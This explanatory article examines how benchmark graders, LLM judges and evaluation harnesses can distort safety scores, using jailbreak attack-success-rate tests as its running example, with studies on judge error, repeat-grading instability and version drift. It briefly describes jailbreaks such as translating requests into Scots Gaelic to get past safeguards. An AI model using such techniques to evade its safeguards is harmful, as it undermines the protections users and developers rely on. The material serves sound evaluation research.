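# Validating the reliability of AI benchmark graders and evaluation harnesses

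## How a benchmark score is produced and what can go wrong

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's performance on them. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and safety teams use them to estimate how often a model will do something harmful, such as explain how to build a weapon. The published result is usually a single percentage.

That percentage depends on the *grader* and the *evaluation harness* as well as the model. The grader turns an output into a verdict or a score. It can be scoring code, a person, or another large language model (LLM), which researchers then call an *LLM judge*. The evaluation harness is the software that runs the tasks, calls the model, invokes the grader and totals the score. Either can be wrong, or can change between two runs, and then the percentage changes even though the model has not.

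### From 200 requests to one percentage

In an invented example, a team wants to know whether a certain jailbreak works on a model it plans to release. A jailbreak is a way of rewording a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. The team applies the jailbreak to 200 harmful requests, and the harness sends each one to the model once. An LLM judge reads each request with its answer and returns "harmful" or "harmless". A "harmful" verdict is a *flag*. The judge flags 12 answers, the scoring code divides 12 by 200, and the team publishes an *attack success rate* of 6%.

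A benchmark score depends first on the requests given to the model. Rewording a request, or putting the same wording in a different template, can turn a refusal into an answer. Repeating a topic also gives it more weight in the score. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set, are requests for bomb-making instructions, so a model's handling of that one topic is counted 24 times.

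When a language model answers, it chooses each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at a temperature of zero, the way a provider batches requests can change an output, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union. Two providers can also serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Sending each request five times and counting it as a success if any attempt succeeds can raise the success rate compared with a single attempt, but cannot lower it.

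The judge model has its own version and prompt. If it runs on a company's servers, the company can update it, and it may then be impossible to reproduce last month's verdicts.

Even simple scoring code has to handle missing verdicts, and how it does so can change the published rate. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges for use in training models, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no verdict on 8 of 200 responses. With eight missing verdicts in addition to its 12 flags, the invented run would have a published rate of 6.0% if the code counted the missing verdicts as harmless, 6.25% if it dropped them and 10.0% if it counted them as harmful.

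Readers can't tell from the 6% figure which of these choices were made. If the harness kept only the total, nobody can recover them, and a score of 9% next month could reflect a worse model, a stricter judge or a repaired bug. Chance also affects the score, since 12 flags in 200 is a small count. A standard 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 10%, and it assumes that the 200 requests are unrelated and that the judge makes no mistakes.

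### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an *exact match*, which compares the answer with a stored string. It costs almost nothing to run, but it rejects "one half" when the stored string is "0.5". In safety testing, the usual variant searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every other answer, including gibberish, as a successful attack.

*Unit tests* are small programs that run the model's code and check what it does. They can be too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Unit tests can also be too shallow and pass incomplete solutions.

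For agents (models that act through tools), a *state comparison* is often more natural. The grader compares the files or database rows that the agent left behind with the expected end state, but it checks only the parts that somebody thought to include. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, read the test code for 25 public tasks of the benchmark APEX-SWE. One task requires the agent to upload a file whose rows match a list of users. Six tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file is in the right place, but none checks the rows. In 13 of the 25 tasks, output with wrong data could pass every test.

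Safety benchmarks rely on LLM judges because they can read open-ended text. But these judges, even newer ones, miss subtle harm and flag text that merely sounds bad. *Jev-as-a-Reward* includes ten answers that human annotators labelled harmful and that the study classes as "confident misses". GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one of the ten. Among the uncertain cases that the study's system sends to a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful answers, but it also flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones (the older GPT-4o-mini flagged 58.1%). The samples are small and weighted toward particular kinds of case, so these results are weak evidence of error rates in ordinary use.

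Human grades usually serve as the reference for checking other graders. RAND, a US research institute, notes that expert grading is slow and expensive, and human graders do not always reach a verdict. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two raters label 240 answers as safe, ambiguous or harmful and then reconcile their disagreements. Only 132 ended up with a clear label. The sample deliberately over-represented answers on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the ambiguous share is higher than it would be in a random sample. Still, for some answers the grading rules do not settle whether to flag them as harmful, and adding a second rater does not help.

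### Reliability, validity and the four counts

*Reliability* means that a measurement gives the same result under the same conditions, and *validity* means that it measures what it is meant to measure. A search for refusal phrases is perfectly reliable, because the same answer always gets the same verdict, but it can still be a poor measure of harm. Hua and colleagues follow the measurement theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who treat validity as the support for a particular interpretation of a score. On that view, the invented 6% may be sound evidence that the judge flagged 6% of answers but weak evidence that 6% of answers would help an attacker.

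To test the second reading, suppose that experts read all 200 answers and the team takes their verdicts as the truth.

| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Judge does not flag | 6 | 182 | 188 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the grader flags (4 of 10, or 40%). *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (182 of 190, or 96%). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are true cases (4 of 12, or 33%).

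The experts' rate is 5% and the published rate was 6%, so the total looks fine. Yet the judge missed most of the harmful answers, and two thirds of its flags were false alarms. The two kinds of error happened to cancel, and on another model or another jailbreak they may not. (A team that knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the total, a method that belongs with the comparison of graders and human labels.)

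Error rates are easy to miscalculate by dividing by the wrong total. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares an automated judge with human experts on 270 answers and reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, which it describes as missing one violation in ten. That figure is the judge's 26 misses divided by all 270 answers, including the harmless ones. The stated precision of 94.4% and the 10 false alarms imply about 170 correct flags. Adding the 26 misses gives about 196 harmful answers, of which the judge missed roughly 13%. The same correction raises the false positive rate from the stated 3.7% to about 13% of the harmless answers.

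### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many papers summarise such a table with one figure, *raw agreement*, which is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Here it is (4 + 182) / 200, or 93%. A judge that never flags anything would score higher, at 95%, because it would agree with the experts on all 190 harmless answers.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

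κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader flagged answers at random, at its own actual rate. The judge flags 6% of answers and the experts 5%, so pₑ = 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.896. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.33. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0, which is exactly what the judge that never flags gets.

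A real case had nearly the same raw agreement but a higher kappa. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge Llama-Guard-3-8B agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 items, and kappa was 0.90. The difference in kappa comes largely from the mix of answers. These figures imply that harmful and harmless answers were about evenly split, which makes agreement by chance much less likely.

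Kappa depends on how common harm is in the sample. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a kappa of 0.85 when half the answers are harmful, but 0.61 when one in twenty is. This makes kappas hard to compare between samples with different shares of harmful answers. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. All five of Llama-Guard's errors were safe answers that it had counted as successful attacks. Publishing the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives avoids both problems and lets readers compute the other measures.

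### How early graders overstated jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues showed in 2024 how much such errors had distorted research on jailbreaks. For example, they tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, but the full outputs were mostly vacuous or incoherent. One output that had seemed to give bomb-making instructions contained nothing usable when read in full.

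They then paid five labelers to rate answers from four models to 60 forbidden prompts, under 17 jailbreaks, and took the median rating for each of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average. A widely used grading prompt for GPT-4 overstated it by 0.21, and OpenAI's moderation tool understated it by 0.16. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking of the jailbreaks correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so a researcher using the search to find the strongest attack would have tended to pick a weak one.

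They attribute this to jailbreaks often making a model less able to answer well, even as they make it more willing to answer. To separate the two effects, they ran the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained it not to refuse, so that willingness could not vary. The jailbreaks that worked best at getting other models to comply tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. Graders that checked only for non-refusal had been counting useless replies as successes.

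The StrongREJECT grader therefore gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The StrongREJECT grader's average error against the human labelers was 0.012. The HarmBench classifier, which another group released at about the same time, did almost as well at 0.013. The test used prompts from StrongREJECT's own set, which may have favoured its grader somewhat. Later audits, including *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), tested the successors of these graders. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found LLM judges only slightly better than chance on adversarial material.

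### Release decisions and official guidance

Companies act on these scores. The Decoder reports that OpenAI uses benchmark results to help decide whether and how to release a model, including in safety assessments under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. If the invented team had a rule against releasing any model with an attack success rate above 5%, the judge's grades would have blocked a release that the experts' grades would have allowed.

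A safety claim should be reproducible, meaning that another team can regrade the stored outputs, rerun the test and reach the same conclusion. Regrading requires the full answers, the verdict on each one, and the judge's version and prompt. The human check in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* covered 300 sampled answers, but the researchers had stored the judge's individual verdicts for only 97, so the other human labels could not be used to test the judge. Rerunning the test also requires the model version, the provider, the sampling settings and the harness code. A rerun will rarely produce the same score, but the new score only needs to support the same decision.

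Official US guidance now covers part of this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until the end of March. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST advises reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising results beyond the benchmark's scope.

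The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft and is more specific about graders. It recommends that evaluators use the same grader for every model they compare, check LLM judges against human judgments on a representative sample, and keep the judge's logs as well as the model's. However, the guide mainly covers capability testing and expressly excludes tests of safeguards, even automated refusal tests, so it does not cover the invented jailbreak test.

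The European Union's code covers safety tests. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires evaluations to have internal validity (results as accurate as possible within the test setting), external validity (results that can stand in for behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. Its examples of how to show internal validity include large samples, repeated runs and reported agreement between human annotators, but not checks of automated graders.

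Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the same text, signatories may proceed with a model after evaluation only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also report how they scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. If a judge disagrees with experts on 7% of answers, as in the invented table, five random samples will show no disagreement about seven times in ten. The chapter also calls for a "sufficiently large" number of further samples, which would be more useful for estimating a grader's error rate. Lighter automated tests during development are exempt from the validity and reproducibility requirements.

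## Grading the same output twice

A team can measure a grader's reliability by grading the same outputs again. The team stores the tested model's outputs, keeps the grader, its prompt and its settings fixed, runs the grading several times and counts the verdicts that change. This check needs no human labels, so it is one of the easiest to run.

Everything the grader reads has to stay the same, including any rubric (the list of criteria it applies). *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had an LLM judge grade 400 code patches five times against fixed rubrics. It separately measured the effect of writing new rubrics, because a new rubric may contain different requirements. The harness must also make a new call to the grader each time. Some harnesses cache earlier responses to save money, and a repeat that reads from the cache will show perfect agreement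 even if the grader is inconsistent.

The amount of disagreement depends on how the team counts it. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge evaluated each medical criterion in a sample three times. Any two runs agreed on 94.6% of the criteria on average, but all three agreed on only 91.9%. Adding runs tends to lower the rate at which all runs agree, so that rate isn't comparable between studies with different numbers of runs. With too few runs, teams will also miss unstable items. If a judge flags an answer one time in ten, five runs will all give the same verdict 59% of the time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) recommends at least five runs per judge.

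### Rerunning the tested model

Rerunning the whole benchmark is a different experiment from grading the same output twice. The tested model writes new answers, so the score can change because of the model, the grader or both.

When the grader is a program, it is easy to tell whether differences in scores come from the grader or the tested model. *Exact on Paper* (2026) rescored 10,140 stored results and found no differences, but restarting the server that ran the tested model changed 24.6% of the generated texts and 1.4% of the graded outcomes.

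Regrading stored outputs tests whether an LLM judge is consistent, but not whether the ranking of models will hold in a new run. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same four models twice on 200 prompts at temperature zero. In one run the models gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe answers respectively, and the other run ranked them in a different order. The judge's verdicts were repeatable when it regraded stored text, so regrading alone would not have revealed that the ranking depended on the run.

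The tested model's responses can vary widely. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's rate of flipping between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. An LLM judge classified the responses, so some of those flips may come from inconsistent grading.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had models choose between a sure payment and a gamble worth 10 game tokens on average, repeating each choice 50 times. From the choices they estimated the sure payment that each model valued as highly as the gamble. The standard deviation of that estimate was 0.312 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for the three other current models. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but a larger standard deviation means the opposite.)

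A team that runs both experiments can separate the tested model's variation from the grader's by subtracting variances. If a success rate has a standard deviation of 2 points when everything is rerun and 1 point when only the grading is repeated, the tested model contributes a standard deviation of √(2² − 1²), or about 1.7 points.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical verdicts

An LLM judge writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token before choosing one. At temperature zero it always chooses the highest-scoring token, so it should give the same response every time.

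Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server that processes many requests together may change that order depending on which other requests arrive at the same time. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can determine which one scores higher. The rest of the grader's response then continues from a different token, and the verdict may change.

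*Exact on Paper* tested this explanation on a server the researchers controlled. They switched on a mode that makes the arithmetic independent of the other requests, and restarts no longer changed any of the generated texts. For models on a company's servers, Ayyagari lists two more possible causes but did not test them. Some models send each token through different parts of the network depending on what else is in the batch, and providers may change their hardware.

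Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested for inconsistent verdicts in aisev, an open-source safety evaluation harness from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The harness called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the pass/fail verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about 50% of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero reduced changes in verdict between repeated gradings but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Even with a setting that forces the judge to take the top-scoring token, the verdict still changed on one or two of seven borderline items. Verdicts can therefore change at temperature zero, but the rate on ordinary answers can't be estimated from seven borderline items.

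Ayyagari's sample is much larger. Four judges, all with fixed model versions and a temperature of zero, compared each pair of chatbot answers ten times. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%, so one judge's flip rate is a poor guide to another's.

A low temperature is still worth using where the provider allows it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. However, Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting, and the GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) required a temperature of at least 1. That study graded 23 students' homework five times, and one student's total varied by 6.5 points with GPT-5 mini as the grader.

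The verdicts that change between runs are mostly on borderline cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a judge that returns a probability with each verdict. Over five runs, every changed verdict was on an item whose average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) argues that a changed vote between two answers may only mean that the judge rates them as about equally safe. Repeat grading is therefore also an easy way to find answers that a person should read.

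### How verdicts can change while the average stays put

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) graded 1,921 pairs of medical answers from the benchmark HealthBench on two different days. Each pair consisted of an answer and a copy with one deliberate medical error. GPT-4.1 scored both at temperature zero, and the pair's label recorded which one scored higher or whether they tied. For the second grading, the researchers cleared all caches and used a new account key.

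The label changed for 252 pairs, or 13.1%. But the original answer scored higher in 30.1% of pairs the first time and 31.2% the second, and none of the overall results changed significantly. The 13.1% also overstates the judge's inconsistency. Each label depends on two gradings with about 11 criteria each, and a changed verdict on one criterion can break a tie. If every changed verdict altered a label, changes in about 0.6% of the verdicts would produce the 13.1%.

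*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Meta in which coding agents ran three times per setting on two benchmarks, of 105 and 150 tasks. GPT-5.5 graded the results twice and Claude Opus 4.8 graded them once. As many as one in six verdicts changed between identical runs, but the repeats accounted for hardly any of the variation in scores. Differences between tasks explained 65–73% of it, and the choice of grader explained 11–24%.

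The "identical runs" appear to be repeats of the agent's work, so the flips probably reflect variation in both the agent and the grader. For regrading alone, the paper reports a Scott's pi of 0.81, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. If the figure refers to pass/fail verdicts, the grader changed at most about 9.5% of them.

A hypothetical benchmark of 150 tasks shows how both findings can be true. The grader scores each task from 0 to 100, and a score of 75 or higher passes.

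| Number of tasks | Score in each run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95 | Always pass |
| 40 | 30 | Always fail |
| 50 | 73 or 77, equally likely | Pass half the time |

Each of the 50 borderline tasks has an even chance of getting a different verdict in a second run, so about 25 of the 150 verdicts (one in six) will change. Roughly half go from fail to pass and half from pass to fail, so the pass rate typically moves by only about 3 percentage points. The average score moves by about 0.1 points, and repetition accounts for 0.2% of the variance in these scores, because the difference between 73 and 77 is tiny compared with the difference between 30 and 95.

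In the same calculation on the pass/fail verdicts, repetition accounts for about a third of the variance, far more than for the underlying scores. A team that publishes pass rates should therefore measure repeatability on the verdicts rather than infer it from the scores.

Rankings can also stay the same when individual verdicts change, though not with every judge. In Ayyagari's study, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the set of top models was the same in all ten runs, whatever the size of the set. With the noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

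### When a few verdicts decide the result

When a score is close to a decision threshold, differences between grading runs can change the decision even if they cancel out on average. In the invented jailbreak test, the judge flagged 12 of 200 answers, and the team's rule barred any model with a success rate above 5%. Suppose the judge flags eight answers every time and another eight half the time. The average run still has 12 flags, and only about four of the 200 verdicts differ between two runs. But in about one run out of seven, the judge flags ten answers or fewer and the model passes. A team that grades once cannot know whether it got one of those runs, so a passing result may be due to luck.

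Rules that require every item to pass are even more fragile. If a submission must meet 20 criteria, and a judge independently passes each one 98% of the time, the submission passes in 67% of runs. Two runs will disagree about any given criterion 4% of the time, but about the whole submission 44% of the time. If the submission clearly fails one criterion, every run fails it, even if the judge's verdicts on the other criteria change.

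*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in current judges. In its benchmark, published in October, AI agents work on open research problems and write up the results. A judge then answers a list of questions about each submission, which passes the integrity check only if it passes every integrity question. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times.

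| Same result in all four gradings | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual integrity questions | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Individual questions about the research | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Integrity check as a whole | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Opus 5.5 graded individual questions more consistently than Astra, but its pass/fail decisions were much less consistent. Lee and colleagues think this is because Opus 5.5's changes were more often on questions that decided whether a submission passed, while Astra's were more often on submissions that had already failed on other questions. Agreement on individual questions is therefore weak evidence that pass/fail decisions are repeatable. Agreement can also be uninformative. Astra was 100% consistent on whether submissions passed both the integrity and completeness checks, but only because it never passed any of them.

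### What majority voting can and cannot fix

The usual remedy is to grade each output several times and take the majority verdict. This works well when the judge is usually right and its errors vary from run to run. If the judge is right about an answer 90% of the time, and the runs are independent, the majority of five runs is right 99% of the time.

If the judge is right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of five verdicts lowers accuracy to 32%. If the judge flags an answer exactly half the time, the majority verdict is as unpredictable as a single one.

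The rule for ties also affects the pass rate. Lee and colleagues combined four gradings and counted a 2–2 tie as a failure, so a question that the judge passes half the time would pass the vote only 31% of the time. That rule is sensible if wrongly passing a submission is the worse mistake.

Averaging the totals is often better than voting on each answer when the result is a published percentage. In the jailbreak example, majority voting would leave the eight uncertain answers as unpredictable as before, so the model would still have about a one in seven chance of passing. Averaging the total number of flags over five runs would cut that chance to about one in 900.

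Neither method corrects an error that the judge makes every time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, splits agreement between repeated runs into the share of cases that get the right verdict every time and the share that get the same wrong verdict every time. That split requires knowing the correct verdicts, which repeat grading alone cannot supply.

The HealthBench regrade probably contains many grading errors that persist across runs. GPT-4.1 gave the original answer and the copy with the medical error the same score in 58.6% of pairs in the first run and 57.2% in the second. For about two thirds of the medical errors that Farrow and colleagues checked, the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content, so more runs would not have given the judge any further criteria to check.

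## Changing the grader while the outputs stay fixed

Repeat grading holds the grader fixed, but graders also change. Suppose the invented team tests a new model some months later with the same jailbreak and the same 200 requests. The judge flags 7 answers instead of 12, so the success rate falls from 6% to 3.5% and the model passes the team's 5% rule. But the company that hosts the judge has updated it since the first test, so the lower rate may reflect a safer model or a more lenient judge.

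To find out, the team can have the updated judge grade the 200 stored answers from the old model. The reported change then splits into two parts:

reported change = (new model − old model, both graded by the new judge) + (new judge − old judge, both grading the old model's answers)

If the updated judge also flags 7 of the old answers, the first part is zero and the second is −2.5 points, so the apparent safety improvement came entirely from updating the judge.

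*Grader drift* is a change over time in the scores a grader gives to the same outputs. To detect it, a team can regrade a fixed set of outputs, called an *anchor set*. The team should run both the old and new versions of the grader on the set several times, because a difference between versions is evidence of drift only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same version.

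Ordinary safety outputs make inefficient anchors because so few of them are harmful. Suppose the updated judge regraded 200 answers, dropping six of the old flags and adding one new one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight, so the result would not establish that the judge had become more lenient. An anchor set should therefore contain more harmful and borderline answers than a normal test run.

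### How far a version change can move scores

*Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to label the style of reasoning in a fixed set of 100 peer reviews. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the same label 84% of the time (kappa 0.77). Sonnet 3.7's labels matched those of the newer Sonnet 4.6 only 33% of the time (kappa 0.14), but matched those of GPT-4o, a model from another company, 71% of the time (kappa 0.58). Each comparison covers only 76 to 85 reviews because some outputs were malformed, but the gap between 84% and 33% is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

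A larger audit, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), measured the direction of such changes. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, then had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The audit included five pairs of older and newer models.

| Version change | Shift in mean score | Change in agreement with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
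| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

The agreement measure is a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which the scores shift but agreement with humans stays within 0.02 of its old value. No pair met that definition. The mean score shifted by more than chance would produce in all five pairs, but agreement clearly changed in four of them, and the result for the Llama pair was inconclusive.

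Tracking weighted kappa would therefore have given a team some warning, but tracking correlation might have given none, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, yet its correlation with the human scores was slightly higher (0.53 against 0.51). If a school had switched between those versions without noticing, its records would have falsely shown a large decline in student writing.

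The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so a team can't assume that newer judges are stricter. Newer judges aren't necessarily more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared neighbouring sizes of the Qwen3 model and successive releases of MiniMax as judges of the same fixed responses from four datasets. After correcting for the number of tests, it found a reliable gain in only two of 18 comparisons, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in accuracy on the datasets of paired answers.

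Similar accuracy does not make two judges interchangeable. If each is right on 85% of yes/no items and they never get the same item wrong, they disagree on 30% of the items.

A harmless change of format can also change the score because of how the harness handles it. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, judges debated which of two answers was better, and the code counted an unreadable first response as a vote for answer A. The harness did not log how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the measured effect came from the debate. Yang and colleagues recommend logging the share of readable verdicts and the rule for handling the rest, and comparing two judges only on items where both gave a readable verdict.

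### Three ways in which a new version can differ

A shift in the average is only one possible result of replacing a judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for an item x as

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the item on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is an offset added to every item, and g converts the total into the reported score. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g, and each change needs a different remedy.

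In an invented example, proposal A scores 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B scores 5 and 8. The old judge weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3.

| Judge | Score of A | Score of B | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6.8 | 5.9 | |
| Moved origin: b falls by 1 | 5.8 | 4.9 | Calibrate: adjust for the offset |
| Changed order: the weights become 0.4 and 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 | Rescore the old items with the new judge |
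| Lost resolution: g becomes almost flat | 6.0 | 6.0 | Withhold the new judge |

Shifting every score by the same amount preserves the ranking but can still change decisions. If proposals need 6 points to pass, proposal A passes under the old judge and fails under the new one.

When the order changes, no formula can convert old scores into new ones. A third proposal with 6.8 on both criteria gets 6.8 from the old judge, the same as A. With the new weights it still gets 6.8, but A gets 5.6. A conversion formula takes only the old score as input, so it cannot give the two proposals different results.

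Many safety judges report only "harmful" or "harmless", so a change of grader appears as flipped verdicts rather than shifted scores. Flips that go mostly one way suggest that the scale's origin has moved. Flips in both directions, beyond those that repeat grading produces, suggest that the new judge ranks the outputs differently. Lost resolution is harder to spot, because a judge that calls nearly everything harmless gives normal-looking results when harm is rare. Grading anchor outputs that people have already labelled harmful would reveal it.

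### Three replacements tested on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested this model on 348 machine-learning research proposals, using 48 as anchors and 300 as a pool. They used downloadable judges and recorded the exact revision of each, so that no company could change a judge during the study. In the table, the shifts are in standard deviations of the scores.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
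|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Mean shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank correlation between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Change in the top 30% of proposals | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two judges put every pair in the same order and around 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

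Between the old and new versions of Qwen, scores mostly shifted by a constant amount, which was nearly the same on the anchors and the pool. The new version also separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old one.

The new version of Gemma could be stricter or more lenient overall than the old one, because the 95% interval for its average shift on the pool runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter. It also ranked the proposals differently, which the average doesn't show. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Its scores correlated more strongly with human reviewers' soundness scores (0.59) than those of the other five judges did (0.29 to 0.35). Switching to a better judge can therefore still make old and new scores impossible to compare.

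The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, so its scores barely distinguished between proposals and its more lenient average is meaningless. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated flawed proposals from sound ones better than the previous version's lists did. A team that spot-checked the written explanations would probably have missed the problem with the scores.

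The 59% change in Mistral's top proposals overstates the effect of the new version. When Zhang and Yang ran the old Mistral judge twice on the pool, 38% of its selection changed between runs. After subtracting the average turnover between runs of the same version, they attribute about 14 percentage points to the version change, compared with 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. For Mistral, those figures imply a total turnover of about 34%. This is probably lower than 59% because 86% of pairs were tied under the new version, so the selection depended on how the code broke ties.

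A newer judge might also score differently because it has more information about the subject. To test this, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. The test therefore rules out missing background facts as the main cause. But the lists contained few of the proposals' known flaws, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of expert criticism.

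### A test on 48 anchors

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge before it grades anything that matters. Their anchor set has 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. Both versions grade it several times with the prompt that the team actually uses, which takes about 200 calls. The team then asks three questions in order:

1. *Has the new judge lost resolution?* Withhold it if more than half of its scores are the same value, or if the gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations.
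2. *Has the order changed?* Rescore the old items, or keep the old judge, if the rank correlation between versions is lower than the correlation between two runs of either version.
3. *Has the origin moved?* Calibrate if the two versions put more than 10% of the anchors on different sides of the pass mark.

The researchers chose these thresholds by convention and finalized them after seeing much of their data, so results on the first three pairs are weak evidence that the test works. They then applied two of the criteria, the gap in the first question and the pass mark in the third, to two new pairs accessed through the companies' servers.

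GPT-5.5 graded the anchors 0.45 standard deviations more strictly than GPT-5.4, and the two gave different pass/fail results on 12.5% of them. Sound anchors still scored well above flawed ones, so the verdict was to calibrate. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one, and their pass/fail results differed on 16.7% of the anchors. The verdict was again to calibrate.

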